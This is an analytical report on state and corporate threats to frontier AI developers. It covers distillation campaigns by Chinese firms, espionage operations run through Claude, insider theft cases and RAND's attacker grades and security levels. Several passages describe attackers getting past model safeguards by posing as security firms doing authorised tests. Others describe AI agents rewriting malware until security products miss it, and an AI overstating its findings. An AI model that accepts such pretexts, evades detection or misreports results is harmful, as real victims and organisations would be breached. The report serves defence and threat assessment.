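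This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a control stopped a rival from getting what it wanted. It also shows how little one developer can achieve alone, because Zhipu still found another model to use as a teacher and used an older Anthropic model to help with grading. Strong safeguards on a new model protect only the abilities that less guarded models lack, whether those models are sold by a competitor or the same developer.

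Anthropic reports from its own research that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can become more capable in biology or hacking even when those answers hardly mention either subject, because general reasoning carries over. It gives no figures for this effect. If the effect is large, developers cannot protect dangerous skills only by withholding answers about dangerous topics, even with a filter that blocks every such question.

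The copied abilities may also spread beyond the company that copied them. Criminals on underground forums are interested in Zhipu's downloadable GLM models, so a criminal who could never run a distillation campaign can benefit from a company's.

### Problems with the evidence

Anthropic describes its evidence in enough detail to make the main accusation plausible. In February it said that it had used technical records of the requests to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that such records also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it had compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published plans. It also said that some other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. But Anthropic has not published any of the underlying records.

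Anthropic also has a stake here, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports US export controls on advanced chips. In its February post, it argued that distillation makes those controls more necessary because copying at scale also takes chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, writes that another common reaction was to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement may affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but it doesn't affect whether the fake accounts existed.

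The joint advisory has a more serious problem with its dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes Grok 4, released in July 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek can't have trained the original R1 on any of these four, because R1 came out in January 2025.

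The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released later in 2025. Even then, three of the four models came out after the period the agencies give, so either the list or the dates must be wrong.

The list for Moonshot contains another oddity, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so training on its answers requires no fake account. These mistakes suggest that someone merged several lists without checking them, and they make the advisory a poor source for which model was trained on which other model's answers. They don't show that the campaigns never took place.

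The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why that matters. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 to make K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July.

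Xian's point is a good argument against any claim that Fable was the basis of K3, but it is weaker against the smaller claim that Moonshot used some Fable data. Anthropic first launched Fable in June, and a company can still add training data to a nearly finished model, as MiniMax's quick change of direction suggests. In September the agencies repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3, but Anthropic's own report does not support this. The report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt, and says that Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus.

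The agencies call the Chinese government only "likely aware" of the campaigns, and they don't explain how they reached that conclusion. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for the article in AsiaOne and found that official ones encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell anyone to distil American models. American officials complained to Chinese regulators in person in July, so the government certainly knew of the accusations by then, but that doesn't show it ordered the campaigns.

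### The replies

The accused companies have mostly let their government respond. Alibaba had not replied to the state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Xian's post comes closest to a detailed defence from inside one of the companies, but it covers only one model.

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*,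 2026).

That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the accusation, which is about how the companies got access more than the technique the ministry defends. Many Chinese models are free to download, so an American company can train on their answers without a false name or a stolen card.

Shen reports that several outside experts called the White House's July claims "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. They may well be right that "theft" is the wrong word, but a company could still have broken a contract or committed fraud to obtain the output.

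### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has a reason to prefer its own version.

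The White House's April memo gives some support to the more modest view. In it, Kratsios concedes that the copiers cannot reproduce an American model's full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The agencies' strongest economic argument is that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, treats this as the advisory's sharpest line. But the agencies do not estimate what the data cost, so readers cannot tell from the advisory whether the true figure is slightly or many times higher.

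How much a rival depends on copying is easier to judge when copying gets harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model about four times the size of its existing one. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu relied on answers from American models enough that losing them disrupted its plans.

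In the same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on the existing model, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, Zhipu's own engineering made up for some of what it could no longer copy.

This test may soon become useless, since a Chinese company could now release a model late because it lacked chips rather than answers to learn from. On 19 November a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. If Moonshot loses that computing power entirely, it expects to need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months.

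## Listing the actors: state services, their contractors and recruited insiders

An intelligence service may want to use another country's frontier models in its own operations, hold a copy of the weights, or find out what rival governments can do with their models. Each aim requires a different kind of access, and the public evidence is much better for some than for others.

| What a state wants | What it has to reach | Public evidence |
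|---|---|---|
| Use in operations | An account, a stolen key or a model anyone can download | Many cases, mostly from Anthropic |
| The weights | The computers that store them, or someone who works with them | No confirmed theft |
| Knowledge of rivals' abilities | Well-informed people and their mailboxes | A phishing campaign and one open request |

### Espionage through ordinary accounts

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state, used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into some of them (The Hacker News, 2025). The group got past Claude's safeguards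 by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

GTG-1002's techniques were mostly familiar. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, and gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score. The group used 30 recognised attack techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software and let it move from one stage of a break-in to the next without waiting for a person. Anthropic devised the score and counts harm to victims in it, so it reflects the company's level of concern more than the hackers' skill. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes produced login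 details that didn't work, so the hackers still had to check its results.

The Russian operation GTG-20006 is a better example of routine spying. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard. This is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, mainly ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The count probably leaves out lighter probing, because the operators also scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

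The group was particularly interested in drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design and suppliers. To reach travellers connected with Ukraine, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest wifi, a method Microsoft had already described in July 2026. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

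Much of the work ran without human involvement. AI agents checked whether security products had started to recognise the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products missed it again. Defenders have long relied on the effort this rewriting takes to slow attackers down. Anthropic thinks the burden now falls on the defenders, "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how often the rewritten malware worked against victims.

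Neither group needed a restricted model, but both gave up some secrecy by using Claude. Anthropic could see GTG-20006's targets, the names of its tools and the handle of one operator, "JackPoterz". A foreign intelligence service would normally work hard to hide this from an American company. GTG-20006 presumably accepted the risk because it had no equally good model it could run privately, though Anthropic doesn't discuss the choice.

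### Models that no developer watches

A state that wants privacy can download a model and run it itself. In *Dark models*, an opinion article, Lee (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that hackers who use Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models don't report misuse. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other downloadable models for reconnaissance and for writing malware. The groups may have been growing anyway, so the models may not explain the whole increase. If Lee is right about the reporting, the public record makes Claude look more popular with spies than it is, because Anthropic looks for them and publishes what it finds.

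Lee also describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Israeli security firm Dream, which investigated, could not tell which model the attackers had used, but found that they had got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test.

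GTG-1002 had told Claude much the same lie. An intelligence service that can set up a convincing security company could repeat it when applying for trusted access. Neither group is known to have tried this.

The most serious suspected breaches of 2026 involved a tool called Artex. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that US officials think hackers tied to China most likely used it against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer as a defensive tool, and hackers adapted it. It has no model of its own, so it relies on outside ones. Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups, including Salt Typhoon, use Artex.

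The officials spoke to the New York Times, whose account Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. China has historically denied such accusations. It is unclear how much damage the breaches did.

Artex typically tries many attacks on publicly known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. The head of a US hacking company told reporters that an attacker working at this speed gives up stealth and depth. If the officials are right, state hackers got into some very sensitive American networks without needing the rare skill that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview. Such a model would help them most against organisations that install fixes promptly, because public flaws are no longer enough to get in.

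### Contractors and students

The hackers behind a state operation may not work for the state. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in a school of computing. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group used Claude to help target about fifty organisations. It also ran a research programme that looked for unknown flaws in security products while the group's members were away. One part of that programme found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month. Thirteen AI agents collected public material, including US military contract notices, on a schedule, and another program summarised it in the style of intelligence reports.

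Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but doesn't name an agency that ordered it. The material the agents collected and the group's reconnaissance of foreign governments both fit the interests of a Chinese intelligence service. The break-ins fit less well, because Anthropic says the group did hands-on work only against victims inside China, where a state service would often have easier ways to get data. Anthropic also says the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, and it doesn't reconcile the two statements.

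The students may have been working for a contractor, or collecting exploits to sell or to impress an employer. The distinction matters less to a developer than to a court, because a student's exploit can end up with a state months later. A background check when the student made it would have found no government job.

Other contractors work for the state much more regularly. Lee describes a group that the FBI calls QTFY, which worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. The group operated from May 2018 to June 2026, and in September 2024 it broke into US Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains used for its scanning and relay systems. QTFY had built its scanner years before hackers could hand scanning to AI agents. A contractor like this has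 long experience and dependable customers, but on a sign-up form it could look like any other small technology firm.

### Spyware vendors and other surveillance suppliers

Spyware is software that secretly watches the owner of a phone or computer. Companies that sell spyware or related surveillance services give governments abilities they could not easily build themselves.

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes was run by S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean supplier, or by someone working for it. The account holder was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, probably for customers in Gulf states. They had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used the later stages against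 real people.

The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. According to its investigation, S2T offered to use false accounts to get into private chat groups, then send phishing messages and compromise people's devices. This supports Anthropic's account of what the platform was for, though Anthropic could not confirm the later steps.

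A supplier can even be one person. In Mali, a Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, built the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The finished platform runs on the service's own machines with a local model, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the subscriber and ended the engineering help.

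In both cases Claude mostly supplied ordinary software engineering and analysis. Two Iranian security units that Anthropic banned sought the same kind of help. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for the software that did the profiling.

None of these users is known to have sought a restricted model. Vendors that break into phones have a stronger motive to seek one than S2T or the Malian consultant, because their products depend on a supply of working exploits. Mythos Preview's results on the Firefox browser would interest any of these vendors.

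### Finding out what rivals know

Some of the information states want about AI is in the email accounts of people who have never worked with a restricted model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports on phishing campaigns that the security company Proofpoint identified. The hackers impersonated other people to approach American AI policy researchers, then tried to break into their cloud accounts.

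Policy researchers know what officials are considering and what companies have told them in private. The hackers were probably after this information, since policy researchers seldom hold model weights or developers' keys. Impersonating an Anthropic employee could also work against people with more valuable access, such as staff at a Project Glasswing partner who expect messages from the company.

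Technology companies are also targets. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which said in June that China-affiliated hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to such companies over the past year. CrowdStrike's statement covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much of the spying was about AI.

### Governments that ask for access

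A government can also ask a developer for access directly. In 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, hosted a closed-door meeting in Singapore, part of the unofficial talks that often prepare the way for official ones. A representative of a Chinese think tank there pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and the company refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* reports that the request alarmed the White House National Security Council, and that US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

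Chinese officials have since complained in private. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which cites Bloomberg, they fear that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon and resent that China cannot have it even for ordinary use. They were drafting possible responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctions on American AI companies. Such sanctions would do Anthropic little harm, since it doesn't do business in China.

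China has a plausible defensive reason to want Mythos. Chinese organisations benefit when Project Glasswing's partners fix software that the whole world uses, but nobody in the project is likely to be checking software that only China uses. An American agency with Mythos could search that software for flaws, and Chinese defenders could not run the same search first. But the access they would need would also let them search American software for flaws. Anthropic could monitor their requests, but it could not control what the Chinese government did with a flaw the model found.

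American agencies have had more success in asking for access, even while their government was fighting Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) says that the NSA was among the early testers and reportedly found several vulnerabilities in its own systems. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed the general point. The NSA was testing its own defences, although the word "hacked" in Gizmodo's headline suggests an attack.

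Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to give the Department of War full access to Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that the company objected to contract language on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government later banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and the company challenged the ban in court. An agency that tests a model on its own networks is an authorized customer, unlike GTG-20006. But the dispute shows that a government with lawful access may still want uses that the developer forbids.

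Allied governments are in a weaker position than American agencies because their access depends on Washington as well as the developer. In June, the US government stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to non-US nationals. Fortune (2026) suggested that the decision could push users towards downloadable models, including Chinese ones.

### Insiders

An insider is someone whose job already gives them access. An outsider with money can recruit one and need much less technical skill. Two recent American cases, one at an AI company and one at a maker of exploits, show how this can work.

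Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. According to US prosecutors, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages over about a year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train its AI models. During this time he was in talks to become technology chief of one Chinese company and was founding another. Google didn't discover the main theft until the end of 2023. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

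Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that an intelligence officer recruited him. Ding's own business plans seem to explain much of what he did, so a search for employees who meet foreign spies could miss someone like him.

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a part of the defence company L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. When the company learned of a leak, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker the same day.

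Prosecutors said that Williams received about $1.3 million and cost his employer $35 million. The payment is very small for a state, and less than the criminal GTG-50020 hoped to get from one victim. Criminals and rival companies could therefore also afford such a bribe, although they may find it harder than an intelligence service would to approach the right person and keep him quiet.

Neither man took the weights of a frontier model. Weights would be harder to remove than documents because the files are so large, and a developer that limits how much data can leave its systems would be more likely to notice the attempt. But an insider could help without taking the weights, by lending someone an account, passing on a key to an unreleased model, or describing how the company protects its storage. The insider would not have to work for the developer, since staff at partner organisations can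 use Mythos too.

AI can also help with recruiting. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-14010, an operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur military units. Claude helped identify people who were under financial stress or separated from their families, wrote messages in the local dialect, and translated replies as they arrived. It declined some of the worst requests, including one for covert interrogation. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Nothing connects the operation with AI companies, but the same method would work on their employees, many of whom describe their jobs and interests in public.

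### Whether a state has taken frontier weights

No government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because one could have happened without anyone outside a few organisations knowing.

States have good reasons to steal models. With its own copy, GTG-20006 could have worked without an American company reading its requests. The Cipher Brief argues that China will be particularly drawn to American companies' internal models, including ones that help with AI research, and that it may want to sabotage them as well as steal them. Money is a less likely motive. Banerjee's short forum post *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to offer a stolen model at a lower price than OpenAI charges for the original. A spy agency would need far fewer chips for its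 own work than a company needs to serve the public.

The closest thing to a public allegation concerns Mythos. In June 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the White House had restricted exports of the model partly because it feared a China-linked group had gained access to it, according to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026). Nobody has confirmed this. AINauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*, a brief news summary, adds that David Sacks, who spoke publicly about the restrictions, pointed to a warning about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said China had not come up in its talks with the government about export controls. Even if Semafor's sources were right about the fear, "access" might just mean that someone used an account.

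In December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments behind the report came from RAND, which had no access to its systems, and that the company deliberately says little in public about its security. The reply gives good reason to doubt how precise the assessments can be, but it doesn't rebut them. They describe what a state could do, without alleging that any state has done it.

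Indirect evidence suggests that China's AI companies, at least, don't have the weights of the best American models. Alibaba would have had little reason to distil Claude if it could have run Claude. The distillation is weaker evidence about the Chinese government. Even if the government knew about it, as the NSA, CISA and FBI think likely, an intelligence service with stolen weights might not share them with Alibaba, because every additional user would make the theft more likely to be discovered. The request in Singapore is similarly weak evidence that Beijing didn't have Mythos at the time, since a government could ask for a model partly to hide that it already had it.

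A developer might not notice a careful theft, or might report it only to the government, which could keep it secret to protect its sources. The kind of monitoring that exposed GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 would not detect use of the stolen model, because the thief would run it on his own machines. The theft would have to be discovered another way, such as through a defector, a captured server, or a foreign model that behaved too much like the stolen one.

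## Rating what each actor can spend and do

A developer can estimate what stealing a frontier model would take and who could do it. A widely used scale from RAND (2024) sorts attempts to steal model weights into five grades of operational capacity (OC). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

| Grade | Staff and skill | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
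|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One broadly capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure. An insider has fewer resources but already has access |
| OC4: standard state operation | 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
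| OC5: top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

The grades rate individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A capable criminal group that attacks victims at random is running an OC2 operation, even if it could manage OC3 against a victim it particularly wanted to breach. A developer therefore has to judge both the most an actor could do and how much of that capability the actor would use against this particular target.

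RAND has not rated the groups that Anthropic and others have described, but the published details allow rough placements.

| Actor | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members who used Mythos Preview | OC1 | No sign of a budget or attack infrastructure |
| The activist GTG-50029 | OC2 | One person working for a month |
| GTG-50020, which sought an unreleased Claude | OC2 to OC3 | Had its own infrastructure, but its size is unknown |
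| Linwei Ding and Peter Williams | OC3 | Insiders |
| Rival AI companies | OC3 | RAND puts industrial espionage here |
| The Russian operation GTG-20006 | OC4 | Probably a state intelligence service |

The placement of rival companies is the least certain. Alibaba could easily afford a $10 million operation, but it has no legal power to tap phone lines and no diplomatic cover for its staff. If a government lent it both, the operation would belong in OC4.

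States also differ widely. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. If that is a yearly figure, it would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations, but a single $1 billion OC5 operation would cost more than the whole year's budget. Such a state could be a serious OC4 threat to an AI developer without ever mounting an OC5 operation.

### The five security levels

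RAND matches the grades with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attackers in the grade with the same number, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and a reputable cloud provider. RAND thinks it stops only the most trivial attackers. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them and hires outsiders to test its defences, but it still has little protection against its own staff.

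At SL3 the developer assumes the attacker may already be inside. Few employees can access the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. The developer also needs two independent layers of defence, so that one mistake doesn't expose everything.

SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

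SL5 requires buildings designed for the purpose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities with links that carry data in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and software that operators can't freely change. Even then, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the matching attackers, while it says SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely" stop theirs.

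### How the chance of success changes between grades

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, and scored the feasibility of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for every grade of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely one operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. A measure normally goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack it prevents.

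Almost anyone can exploit exposed passwords and keys. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts about the theft of research ideas instead of weights. The experts rated attacks using exposed credentials as feasible even for OC1, because such attacks depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. The same should be true of stealing weights, at least for the first step of a break-in.

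The same experts thought tampering with hardware before it reaches the victim was much harder for OC1 and OC2, who usually lack contacts at manufacturers, physical access to the equipment or the ability to keep an operation going for long.

Side-channel attacks are harder still. They recover secrets from physical traces, such as the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. RAND asks for protection against the simplest of these signal attacks only at SL4 and above, which suggests its experts thought OC3 attackers couldn't carry them out. This is only an inference, since RAND also adjusted the levels after further discussion.

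RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack vectors to be beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. A skilled criminal group or an insider might therefore be able to use up to 30 vectors against a weakly protected company.

The scores apply to a single operation, but a determined attacker can try again. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. A state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year could direct ten of them at one developer.

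Some of the scores have a weak basis. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND roughly averaged their views. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and differed particularly over side-channel attacks. RAND also warns that public cases understate what states can do, because most state operations never become public. The scores are therefore least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that are hardest for developers to stop.

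### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level that is enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) gives the same rating and says the companies can cope with routine attacks.

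Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, which could not verify the report.

Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its systems is fair, but the company's own August risk report points to a similar conclusion. As Faisal summarises it, Anthropic said its protection for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It treated as "out of scope" both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

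Anthropic's admission about insiders matters because RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. A company that can't stop a sophisticated insider may fall short of SL3 even if no criminal group could get in from outside. But if by "sophisticated" Anthropic means only employees working for a foreign service, it could still be close to SL3.

In Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen says stronger security would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require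 it.

The companies have started to hire people who know how spies work. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. These hires can help a company recognise attempts to recruit its staff as spies, but they can't replace the isolated storage that SL4 requires.

A rating on this scale covers only the theft of weights. It doesn't measure how well a company protects customers' accounts or detects distillation, so an OC1 intruder with a stolen API key could still use a model whose weights are at SL3. It also doesn't cover small secrets such as research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a separate set of levels for those, because someone can memorise an idea or give it away in conversation, which is impossible with terabytes of weights.

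CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI using Claude. Breaking into a company falls far short of obtaining its model weights, so this doesn't contradict the SL3 rating. But three people are far fewer than the ten professionals in RAND's description of OC3, which raises the question of whether headcount is still a good measure of what an attacker can do.

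### When AI supplies the skill

RAND published its scale in 2024, when attackers who needed more skill mostly had to hire someone or spend years learning. The study of banned Claude accounts by Guru and colleagues gives some idea of how much skill still matters. It covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques.

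Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. With addition, someone who had written working malware but not yet used it would still get a score, which helps a company that wants to catch attackers early. But the score doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed.

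The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, but requests for help shifted somewhat from developing attack tools to finding accounts on a victim's network and extracting data automatically. Those last two tasks usually come after a break-in.

Technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques an actor used was an equally poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

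How people used the model was more informative. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network, was the strongest marker of high risk of any technique. The 54 actors who used the model for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

These results fit the cases in which one person did the work of a team, but they have several limits:

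- Like Anthropic's case reports, the study covers only people the company caught. Including the others could make the correlation stronger or weaker.
- Choosing accounts with plenty of detail favours people who did a lot of their work through Claude.
- Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. Claude itself also improved during the year.
- Anthropic judged skill from what it could see of each actor, and errors in that judgement would tend to lower the correlation.
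- The study has no comparison group of hackers working without AI, and it doesn't record how often novices and experts succeeded against the same defences.

The study therefore suggests only that, among the people Anthropic caught, low skill was not much of a barrier to worrying use of Claude. It doesn't show that a novice with Claude can get past SL2.

RAND's definitions of the grades still work, because each describes an operation "comparable to" a certain number of people working for a certain time. If one person with AI agents does what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, that is an OC3 operation. RAND also says that its labels, such as "cybercrime syndicates", are only examples and that the definitions take precedence. But the actors who belong in each grade have changed, and a developer can no longer assume that a lone attacker is OC1 or OC2.

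Public tests give some idea of how far AI has moved people up the scale. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an undefended network that would take a person about 20 hours, while ten people working for three months would put in nearly 5,000 hours. Newer models do much better on tests of complete attacks, and an attacker can run many copies at once, so the gap has probably shrunk. But these tests don't show that a model can replace an OC3 team against a company that is watching for intruders.

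AI also weakens the link between an attacker's own money and what he can spend. Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost almost $20,000, about twice the OC2 budget. A thief with a stolen API key doesn't have to pay such bills. METR lost about $600,000 in credits, which is 60 times the OC2 limit. For work that a model can do, a criminal with little money can now operate on an OC3 budget for as long as the stolen key works.

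### What money, patience and people still buy

A stolen key doesn't help much with attacks that happen away from a computer. Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, seven involve unauthorised physical access and five involve human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable RAND mentions that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, but someone still has to get close enough to plug it in.

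Bribes can cost more than a criminal group can spare. Williams received about $1.3 million, which is more than RAND's budget limit for an entire OC3 operation. An employee who could copy a frontier model might ask for more, since he would be risking a very well-paid job as well as prison. A state can pay that much and also offer him somewhere to live afterwards.

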